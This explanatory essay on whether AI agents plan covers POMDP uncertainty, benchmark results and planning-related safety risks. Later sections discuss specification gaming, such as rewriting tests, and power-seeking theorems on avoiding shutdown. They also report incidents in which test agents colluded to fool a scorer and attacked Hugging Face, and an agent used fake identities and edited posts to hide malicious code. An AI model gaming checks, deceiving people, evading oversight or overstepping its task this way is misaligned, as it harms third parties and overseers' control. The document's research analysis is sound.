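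For example, Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a row of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent is equally likely to start in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west, and it stays put if there is no square that way. The agent can estimate where it is even when it doesn't see the goal. If it doesn't see the goal after one move, it has a 10% chance of being in the first square and a 45% chance of being in each of the second and fourth. If it tries again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth square rises to about 74%.

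If the model is correct, the belief contains everything from the agent's past that could help it choose well, so the agent can discard the history that led to that belief.

Researchers also use POMDPs to describe language-model agents. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), for example, describes an agent that acts on its history of observations. But an ordinary language-model agent doesn't explicitly calculate a belief from that history. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) warn that one informative observation can make such an agent settle on the wrong explanation. They added a separate program that does the Bayesian calculation and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities. In tests on two problems, they report better results, more accurate probabilities and more consistent decisions. But someone has to supply the program with a POMDP first, and writing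 one is much easier for a puzzle than for the web.

### A flight, a train and an availability check

Suppose an agent has only one attempt to get a traveller to a meeting. Always flying succeeds with probability 0.7, the chance that the flight has a free seat. Always taking the train succeeds with probability 0.9, whether or not the flight has a seat.

The agent can also check whether the flight has a seat before it chooses. The check is right 90% of the time, both when there is a seat and when there isn't. Checking doesn't change whether there is a seat, so the agent can skip the part of the belief update that deals with changes. After a "yes", its belief that there is a seat rises from 0.7 to

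(0.9 × 0.7) ÷ (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.63 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.955

The flight is now the better choice, because 95.5% is higher than the train's 90%. After a "no", the probability of a seat is 0.07 ÷ 0.34, or about 21%, so the agent should take the train. The best policy is therefore to follow the check's result. The table shows how often this works.

| Free seat? | Check returns | Probability | Agent takes | Chance of success | Probability × chance |
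|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.63 | Flight | 1 | 0.630 |
| Yes | No | 0.07 | Train | 0.9 | 0.063 |
| No | Yes | 0.03 | Flight | 0 | 0.000 |
| No | No | 0.27 | Train | 0.9 | 0.243 |

The last column adds up to 0.936, so the agent succeeds 93.6% of the time. The value of the information is the difference between this and the best success rate without the check, or 3.6 percentage points. If getting to the meeting is worth 1,000 euros to the traveller and missing it is worth nothing, the agent should pay up to 36 euros for the check. A perfect check would raise the success rate to 97%. A check that was right only 75% of the time would be worthless, because the agent should take the train whatever the result.

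Sometimes it's worth gathering information more than once. In the tiger problem, a standard test case that Kaelbling and colleagues analyse, an agent must open one of two doors and knows that a tiger is behind one of them. It can listen first, for a small penalty. If listening gives the right answer 85% of the time, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the difference has to be five. Either way, the agent is about 96 or 97% sure by the time it opens a door. These figures assume that errors are independent, which may not be true for a travel-booking agent that checks the same airline site twice.

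### A check that always returns "yes"

If someone else forces the check to return "yes" every time, the agent still follows the check, so it always flies and succeeds only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored the check and took the train would succeed 90% of the time. Forcing the check to return "no" would lower the agent's success rate much less, because the agent would always take the train.

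The false answers cause harm only because the agent trusts them. If it knew that the check always returned "yes", the answer would give it no information about the flight. Its belief would stay at 0.7 and it would take the train. In POMDP terms, the agent has the wrong O, the function that describes how observations relate to states, so it calculates a 95.5% chance of a seat when the real chance is 70%.

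If the attacker forces a "yes" on more than about 15% of trips, the agent would do better on average to ignore the check.

### Outcomes nobody listed

In the examples so far, someone has listed every possible outcome in advance. The flight either has a seat or doesn't, and the train either works or doesn't. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the planner has a "complete and correct model" of how the world changes, but planners rarely have one outside simple problems.

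Suppose air traffic controllers go on strike. The flight has a free seat and the check correctly returns "yes", but the plane never takes off. The agent's model has no state for this, and the belief update can't add one because it only moves probability between states already in the model. The agent's policy is optimal under its model, but the 93.6% success rate holds only if there are no strikes. If more than about 6% of flights with free seats are cancelled, and trains are unaffected, the agent should take the train even after a "yes".

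A strong plan has the same weakness, since it guarantees success only for the outcomes in the model. Outcomes missing from the model are therefore a more serious problem than modeled outcomes with unknown probabilities, because a developer can at least prepare for the modeled ones.

The developer could add "something else happens" to the list and tell the agent to stop and ask the user in that case. This is better than nothing, but nobody can calculate how well it will work without knowing what has gone wrong. For example, the user might be on a plane and unable to answer.

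Ghallab and colleagues accept that no model is perfect and recommend making a new plan when a problem appears. In the strike example, this works if the agent hears about the strike before the last train leaves. It's less useful if the first sign of trouble is a mistake the agent can't undo, or if the agent never notices anything unusual.

### Randomness in the agent

The planning definition requires a non-deterministic environment, but an agent's own choices can also be random. A language model can assign a probability to each available action, and the software can then pick one at random according to those probabilities.

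In a POMDP, an agent with a good memory and a correct model gains nothing from acting randomly, because it can take the best action each time. If the traveller's agent follows the check 95% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, its success rate falls from 93.6% to 92.2%, even though the flight, the train and the check are as reliable as before.

Randomness can help an agent with no memory. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that such an agent might take the same action in every place that looks the same and get stuck in a loop. An occasional random choice could get it out.

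A single failed trip may not show whether the agent or the environment caused the failure. A tester can learn more by giving the agent the same history of observations several times. If it chooses different actions, at least some of the randomness comes from the agent.

### How uncertainty leads to risk

Different kinds of uncertainty seem to lead to different kinds of risk, though this is an interpretation and not a result from planning theory.

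The main risks from unclear objectives are to safety. A POMDP includes a reward function that defines exactly what the agent should achieve, whereas the Lisbon user only wrote a short request. In *PABU* (2026), which also models language-model agents as POMDPs, the reward depends only on whether the task has succeeded when it ends. An agent that completes the task but cancels the user's other trip would therefore get the full reward, unless the definition of success ruled this out. Better planning doesn't solve this problem and might make it worse by helping the agent find more ways to reach a badly defined goal.

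An agent that can't see the state directly has to rely on its observations, which creates a security risk because an attacker who controls those observations can influence what the agent does. Measuring a source's usual accuracy doesn't help much against this risk, because a check that is right 90% of the time on ordinary days may be wrong whenever someone can profit from the error.

Variable outcomes make an agent less reliable, whether the variation comes from the environment or from the agent itself. Even with a correct model, no attacker and no randomness of its own, the traveller's agent fails on 6.4% of trips. In about half of these failures, the check wrongly returns "yes", and in the rest the agent takes the train and it doesn't work. The agent already chooses as well as it can with this information, so only a better check or more dependable transport would reduce its failures.

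Outcomes that the developer didn't list can contribute to any of these risks. The developer might forget to rule out cancelling other trips, fail to imagine that someone could tamper with the check, or leave strikes out of the model. In each case, the agent could follow its plan perfectly and still fail the traveller.

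## Do today's AI agents plan?

Under the planning definition, a language-model agent is an AI agent only if it can plan. People who disagree about whether it can are often discussing different claims. Some mean that language models write text that looks like a plan. Others mean that the plans work. The strongest claim is that a model represents future steps internally and that these representations affect what it does now.

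Nobody disputes that models write plan-like text, but this is weak evidence that they plan. Their training text contains many travel itineraries, so a model can write a convincing one for Lisbon even if its train times are wrong. The other two claims need evidence.

### Plans that work

Puzzles are a convenient test of planning because a program can check whether a plan solves them. In Blocksworld, for example, the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. In 2023, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues released PlanBench, a collection of such problems for language models. Its Blocksworld tasks had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps, but the models still did badly. The group's *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, from the same year, reported that GPT-4, the best model tested, had an average success rate of about 12% across several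 types of problem. Scores fell sharply when researchers hid the meaning of the names in a problem, according to a summary in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026). Kambhampati and others concluded that language models shouldn't plan alone, and proposed having a separate program check their plans.

Newer models do much better. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. The tasks included Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, elevator schedules, and sandwich orders for children with allergies. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. (An earlier version of the paper was titled *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*; the current one adds models from 2026.)

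For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners, which search for plans without a language model. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They also replaced the name of every action, property and object with a random string. This doesn't affect a classical planner, but a language model can no longer use what it has learned about trucks or sandwiches.

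| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the working plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. The classical planners still need far less computation, since they run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds. They also have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan, but this test accepted any plan that worked.

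Researchers disagree about what models are doing when renaming lowers their performance. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* takes the drop as confirmation that models use their knowledge of the world instead of searching through possible steps. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, also found a large drop. As they replaced more of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld tasks, the success rate of an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, fell from 67.5% to 40%. But 40 tasks is a small sample, and part of the drop may come from copying errors, because a plan also failed if the model got one of the meaningless names wrong.

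This explanation is plausible for DeepSeek-R1, which lost 41% of its solved tasks, but much less so for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 6%. A better objection is that Gemini often recognised the puzzle anyway. In its written reasoning, it identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. But recognising the puzzle doesn't seem to explain its score, because it had a net loss of seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never identified.

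### Plans with missing information

These puzzles are deterministic and fully described, so a fixed sequence of actions is enough. The planning definition asks for more than that.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on tasks with missing information. In one task, the agent knows which of nine rooms holds a coin but not how the rooms connect. Some agents guessed the connections and planned all the way to the coin, while others planned only as far as they had already seen. Both approaches had similar success rates, but the guessing agents made many more failed attempts. Hints such as "83% of the time, room 3 is west of room 8" made guessing more worthwhile. Guessing agents that got these hints needed about 40% fewer calls to the model than the cautious agents, which didn't get them.

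Huang and colleagues also found that models treated stated probabilities almost as facts. This would be a serious weakness in an AI travel agent that reads "the 18:40 is usually on time". The test's design partly explains the result, though, because the guessing agents had instructions to fill in every missing fact, and some had to write their guesses in a formal language that has no easy way to express "probably".

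### Unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and takes one action per turn. The player must work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The foundation kept a game only if at least two out of ten people could finish it the first time they saw it.

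The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline. The foundation squares the ratio, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level. A low score can therefore mean either that a model fails or that it succeeds but takes many more actions than the baseline.

In March 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets long. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

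Astra wrote plans in its notes, using its own shorthand. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two of a game's mechanisms in the order they should happen. This is close to McDermott's sense of a plan, because Astra writes out its later steps and works on them before it acts. The plan is also context-specific, since Astra had to learn the game's rules by playing.

As ARC Prize points out, the games are deterministic and much more limited than the real world. So ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in the "previously unspecified environments" mentioned in the introduction to Mitchell and colleagues' paper, not the "non-deterministic environments" in their definition. This difference matters less at first, because the player doesn't know what any button does and can treat the results as non-deterministic. But a rule the player has learned always holds, while what an agent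 learns about an airline's website may not.

On this evidence, the best current agents meet the planning definition, which doesn't require them to plan well every time. The length of task an agent can finish, which the testing organisation METR calls its "time horizon", reflects its reliability.

### Is the planner the model or the whole system?

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The model was the same in both, so the gap has to come from another part of the system. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than its best score with the standard scaffold.

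OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages when the history got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but its explanation makes sense, because part of the plan was in the text that the scaffold discarded.

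The model matters too. With the standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. (TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes up two scaffolds.)

Sometimes the scaffold contains strategies that people worked out. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the games, then tried them on others. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one of these, but on another game it scored 0% either way. The 97.1% therefore seems to be partly due to the people who built the scaffold.

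In other cases, ordinary code does the searching. Some of the agents in Huang and colleagues' study only wrote a formal description of the problem, and a classical planner found the steps. In a separate test that allowed Astra to run code, it wrote its own planning programs, including a maze solver for a game with guards and patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what it saw.

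Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, recommends evaluating the model, memory, tools and checking programs as one system. The planning definition fits this view because it refers to "computer software systems", whichever component finds the steps. Knowing what the model contributes is still useful for assessing risk, because a developer can change the scaffold quickly. Sol's score nearly tripled without any change to the model, so a poor result in one scaffold is weak evidence that a model can't plan.

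### Must a capable agent have a model of its environment?

Test scores show that plans work, but not how a system produces them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't be good at a wide range of multi-step goals unless it has learned how its environment behaves. A "world model" here is an estimate of T, the transition probabilities in a POMDP.

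The proof shows how to recover these probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a payment goes through 70% of the time, and an agent with ten attempts can pursue one of two goals: more than six successful payments, or six or fewer. A good agent pursues the first, which has a 65% chance. If the threshold rises from six to seven, it should switch to the second, because the chance of more than seven successes is only 38%. Someone who sees where the agent switches can infer that the probability is about 70%.

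The theorem makes several assumptions:

- the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other
- the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random
- for every goal with up to n steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance

If P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent, then

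|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. In the payment example, if δ is 0.1, the error is at most 22 percentage points when n is 11, and at most 7 when n is 101. But the theorem still allows a very capable agent to treat a rare outcome as impossible, because if an outcome has a 1% chance, the maximum error at n = 101 is about 1.5 percentage points.

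Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. This supports the idea that multi-step goals make a world model necessary.

The experiment used an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

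It isn't clear how far this applies to the Lisbon agent. The agent can't see the full state of the airline's systems, websites change, and nobody has shown that it comes close to the best possible success rate on a wide enough range of goals. Richens and colleagues say they don't know what an agent would have to learn if it could see only part of its environment.

They also say the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. For example, someone could calculate the best action for every situation and goal in advance and store the answers in an enormous table. A program that looked up its actions in the table would satisfy the theorem without considering any future steps.

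### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers look for plans more directly, by examining a network's internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. The researchers gave the model a first line that ended with "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, features associated with the word "rabbit" were active, and it ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". This is good evidence that the model had represented the end of the line in advance, and that this affected the words leading up to it.

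Richens and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error. In that study, Bush and colleagues found parts of the network's upcoming route in its internal activity, and they could change the route by changing this activity.

These experiments show that neural networks can represent future steps. But planning a rhyme one line ahead is very different from planning a two-day trip or a large bug fix, and the Sokoban network wasn't a language model. For long tasks, OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 suggests that agents keep much of the plan in text.

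### Does the model use the ability it has?

A system that can plan may not do so. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues measured how fully models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They tested each skill a task requires separately, estimated how well each model should do on the task if it used those skills fully, and compared this estimate with its actual performance. For instance, an AI travel agent would show low goal-directedness if it could compare hotel prices when asked to do only that, but booked the first hotel it found when arranging a whole trip.

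Most of the Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in a 2025 study weren't fully goal-directed, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. Newer models may differ.

An earlier measure, by MacDermott, Everitt and colleagues (2024), depends on how well an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. The measure requires no knowledge of the system's internals, so it can't show whether the system plans.

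### The deflationary view

Some people think talk of planning distracts from simpler explanations. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) criticise official definitions for describing software in human terms. They say that an agent's autonomy comes from its prompts, permissions, sandboxing (limits on where its code can run) and orchestration code. In their view, a very advanced model that only generates text has no agency, but an older, smaller model is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can write to a database. On this view, if an agent reads personal data it doesn't need, the developer should have restricted its access.

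They are right that a developer can most easily prevent harm by limiting an agent's tools. An agent with no payment tool can't spend the user's money, however well it plans. The ARC-AGI-3 results also partly support them, since a better scaffold can make the same model look far more capable.

But permissions determine which actions are available, not which ones the agent takes or in what order. Osmond and Jego seem to accept this elsewhere, where they write that agents generate new, unprogrammed paths to an objective. Sol and Astra scored very differently with the same standard scaffold, so something about the models must explain the difference.

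They also argue that a language model performs "probabilistic inference" and not reasoning. This doesn't settle whether today's agents plan either, because a chess engine only performs arithmetic and still compares sequences of future moves.

### Which risks need real planning?

Some risks do depend on the agent making a plan that works. An agent can get around a guardrail only if it finds a series of permitted actions that succeeds. To free up money for one trip by cancelling another, it has to connect two bookings that the user never mentioned together. These risks are likely to grow as agents get better at planning, whether the model finds the steps itself or writes a program that finds them.

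Whether the model represents the steps internally matters less for these risks, because the user loses the other trip either way. It matters more to someone trying to stop the agent in time. A person or another program may be able to read a plan in the agent's notes before the agent acts. If the plan exists only in the model's internal activity, they would need interpretability tools to detect it, and the notes could look harmless.

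Other risks arise even if the agent doesn't plan. A scaffold runs any valid tool call the model produces, so a model that is only imitating how people write about tidying a mailbox can still delete emails. Without planning, it can also send a payment to the wrong account or copy a hidden instruction into a tool call.

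## Which safety risks come from planning?

An agent that plans badly can delete the wrong email, but even one that plans well can do harm if the harm helps with the task or at least doesn't get in the way. This can happen without an attacker, even when every step goes according to plan. Such harm can arise in several ways, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

### Harmless steps that add up

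Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on her laptop and cut her monthly bills. The agent finds her photos both on the laptop and in a paid cloud account. It deletes the laptop copies and then cancels the cloud account, so she loses her photos. Either step alone would have been harmless, and she would have approved it, because the other copies would have remained.

A guardrail that checks each action against a list of permitted ones can't catch this, because an action's safety depends on the state in which the agent takes it. Approving whole sequences in advance isn't practical either, because 20 permitted actions can form about ten trillion sequences of ten steps.

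Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend checking a plan against the user's constraints before the agent acts on it. This would save the photos if the constraints included keeping at least one copy of every file. But an agent that plans only a step or two ahead never has a complete plan for anyone to check, so the software would also have to compare each new step with what the agent has already done. (Attackers can set up such combinations on purpose, and François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, count the limited defences against "compositional attacks" on agents among the field's gaps.)

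### Side effects the objective doesn't mention

Suppose the Lisbon agent has to find the cheapest trip that gets the user to her meeting. One itinerary costs 410 euros. Another costs 409 but requires a change to her frequent-flyer account that wipes out ten years of points. If the objective leaves out the points, they have a weight of zero, so saving one euro outweighs losing all of them.

The developer could add the points to the objective, but then it would still leave out something else. Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a more general penalty. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be quite arbitrary. The agent then loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing:

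reward = task reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Wiping out the points would make many future trips more expensive, so the method could penalise it even if nobody had thought about points. The method produced cautious behaviour in small simulated worlds. It's harder to apply to a travel agent, because buying any ticket changes what the user can do next, and a large enough λ would stop the agent from booking anything.

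### Gaming the specification

Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of an objective without achieving what its author wanted. An agent that causes a side effect, by contrast, may still have done the job.

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program trained to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, and it never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players. Similarly, a coding agent whose only objective is to make the tests pass might rewrite the tests.

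The boat program found its trick by trial and error over many games. A planner can find one before it acts, and more searching makes this more likely. For example, suppose one in every thousand possible plans would satisfy the test without doing the job, and an agent looks at plans at random. It has about a 1% chance of finding such a loophole if it considers ten plans, and over a 99% chance if it considers 5,000. The agent might not use the loophole if a plan that does the job scores just as well, but if the task is impossible, only the loophole scores.

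### The wrong goal from the right rewards

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when every reward in its training was correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When they then put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles.

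The dodging shows that the program was still competent in an unfamiliar situation, but it used that competence to get to the end of the level. An AI travel agent might make the same kind of mistake if the person who sent the request was always the traveller in its training. When a secretary asks for a flight for her boss, the agent might find an excellent flight but book it in the secretary's name. Tests that resemble the training wouldn't reveal the problem, because booking for the sender and booking for the traveller would give the same result.

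It's unclear how often this happens in language-model agents, which can read a goal in words and ask about it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises doubts about whether arguments that AI will seek power because of goal misgeneralisation and badly specified rewards apply to language models.

### Means that suit almost any goal

An instrumental goal is a goal an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For example, the Lisbon agent needs a way to pay before it can buy a ticket. That goal is harmless, but the worry is that some instrumental goals help achieve nearly any other goal and conflict with what people want.

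Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources. It would do this even without fearing death or loving money, because it can't win games while it is off and can find better moves with more computing power. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

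Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the argument more general. He claimed that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. These goals include survival, resources, better technology, better reasoning and keeping one's current final goals. For example, a chess robot can expect to win fewer games of chess if someone makes it play draughts from tomorrow, which gives it a reason to keep its current goal.

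### One final state or three

Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). In a toy case that shows the main idea, an agent can press one of two buttons. The left button leads to a single final state, where the agent stays forever. The right button lets it choose among three other final states. Each of the four states has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so the probability of a tie is zero.

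One state is behind the left button and three are behind the right, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. A perfect agent will therefore press the right button 75% of the time. If the state on the left is "switched off", the agent will avoid being switched off 75% of the time, even though nobody gave it a goal about survival. With n states behind the right button, the probability is n ÷ (n + 1), so 99 states would make it 99%.

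The result doesn't really depend on chance. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the largest is behind the right button. The theorem is based on the same kind of count, of how many ways of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states favour each choice.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the average reward a perfect agent could get from a state across many reward functions. In the toy case, if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 0.5 after pressing the left button and 0.75 after pressing the right one.

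The full theorem covers the states, or cycles of states, in which an agent can end up. If one set of these contains a copy of another, then ending up in the larger set is at least as good under most reward functions. ("Most" here allows a tie, unless the larger set adds something useful.) Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so in many environments avoiding it is better under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. Even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score, avoiding the ghosts tends to be better, because a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

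Keeping options open can also be good. For example, a robot crossing a room may tend to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it rules out every future in which it's intact.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem about where agents end up depends on several assumptions:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the full state
- the agent follows an optimal policy
- it cares about its average reward over the very long run, and not about getting rewards soon
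- the larger set of outcomes contains an exact copy of the smaller one
- every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Turner's thesis extends some of the results to near-optimal policies. Turner and colleagues also say they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power away from others.

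The last assumption seems the most important, because developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. In the toy case, if the three states on the right always have equal rewards, the 75% falls to 50%, because there are effectively only two outcomes to compare. If the developer gives the highest reward to switching off on request, the agent presses the left button every time.

If the agent instead can't choose among the three states and ends up in one at random, then with evenly spread rewards it has reason to press the right button only half the time. So extra options are valuable to an agent only if it can identify the best one and steer towards it, and in that sense this risk depends on planning.

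### Gallow's criticism

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considers agents with randomly selected desires, but he reaches a much weaker conclusion than Bostrom. He finds that rational agents would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving their desires, and towards "choices which afford more choices later on" (quoted in *The Veto Variable*, 2026), but not towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He thinks these biases give, at best, weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

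The size of a bias matters as much as its direction. The bias in the toy case looks large because the agent compares one final state with three. If the left button led to 1,000 states and the right button to 1,001, the right button would be better only about 50.02% of the time. *The Veto Variable* relies on instrumental goals for its argument but concedes that their strength is an open question.

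*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* extends Gallow's point, arguing that if randomly chosen desires don't lead to dangerous power-seeking, anyone who predicts it must state and defend assumptions about what AI systems will want and how people will build them.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a partial defence of the original claim. It too uses random final goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants. On this account, power is useful for most goals, but that may not help much in predicting an agent's behaviour, because its options can't always be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. The prediction is stronger for an agent that has a good chance of gaining almost complete power.

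This seems about right. The theorem gives a reason to expect trouble from a near-perfect planner with an unknown goal, but today's agents are imperfect planners, and their developers know what they trained the agents to do. We have to learn how such agents behave by observing them, either in experiments or when accidents happen.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate, and they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August.

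In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. The instructions made clear that other methods would fail. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into through the intended flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and some had budgets that let them run for days. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with the usual filters against cyber misuse turned off.

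OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. So they began a large joint effort to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

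In fact, OpenAI hadn't implemented any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. In planning terms, they had a wrong model of their environment, and their plan to get past the supposed check included attacking a real company.

This is an attempt at specification gaming, and it involved a lot of planning. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed on smaller tasks to others. The agents had rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto it. But METR also found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help, and many just hoped to find something useful.

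The evidence on instrumental goals is mixed. METR had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. This looks like Bostrom's resource acquisition. (The categories overlap, and METR didn't have time to check them closely.)

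The agents' behavior matches the prediction of self-preservation less well. Many agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own runs but might help the others. One that still had a large budget eventually agreed to end its run, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with Omohundro's argument, in which survival matters only while it helps with the goal, but it shows that a developer can't assume a goal-directed agent will always try to keep running.

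The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part, but METR found none that tried to alert a person.

METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and found that it made errors and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves, and their remit didn't cover how its behaviour arose in training. One researcher told them that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases, which might explain some of what happened.

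### The UK institute's 122 runs

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem while testing seven models on security challenges in simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

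In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's code reviewer. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. It hadn't specifically told them not to use the internet in this way or deceive people. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. That mistake can't be the full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

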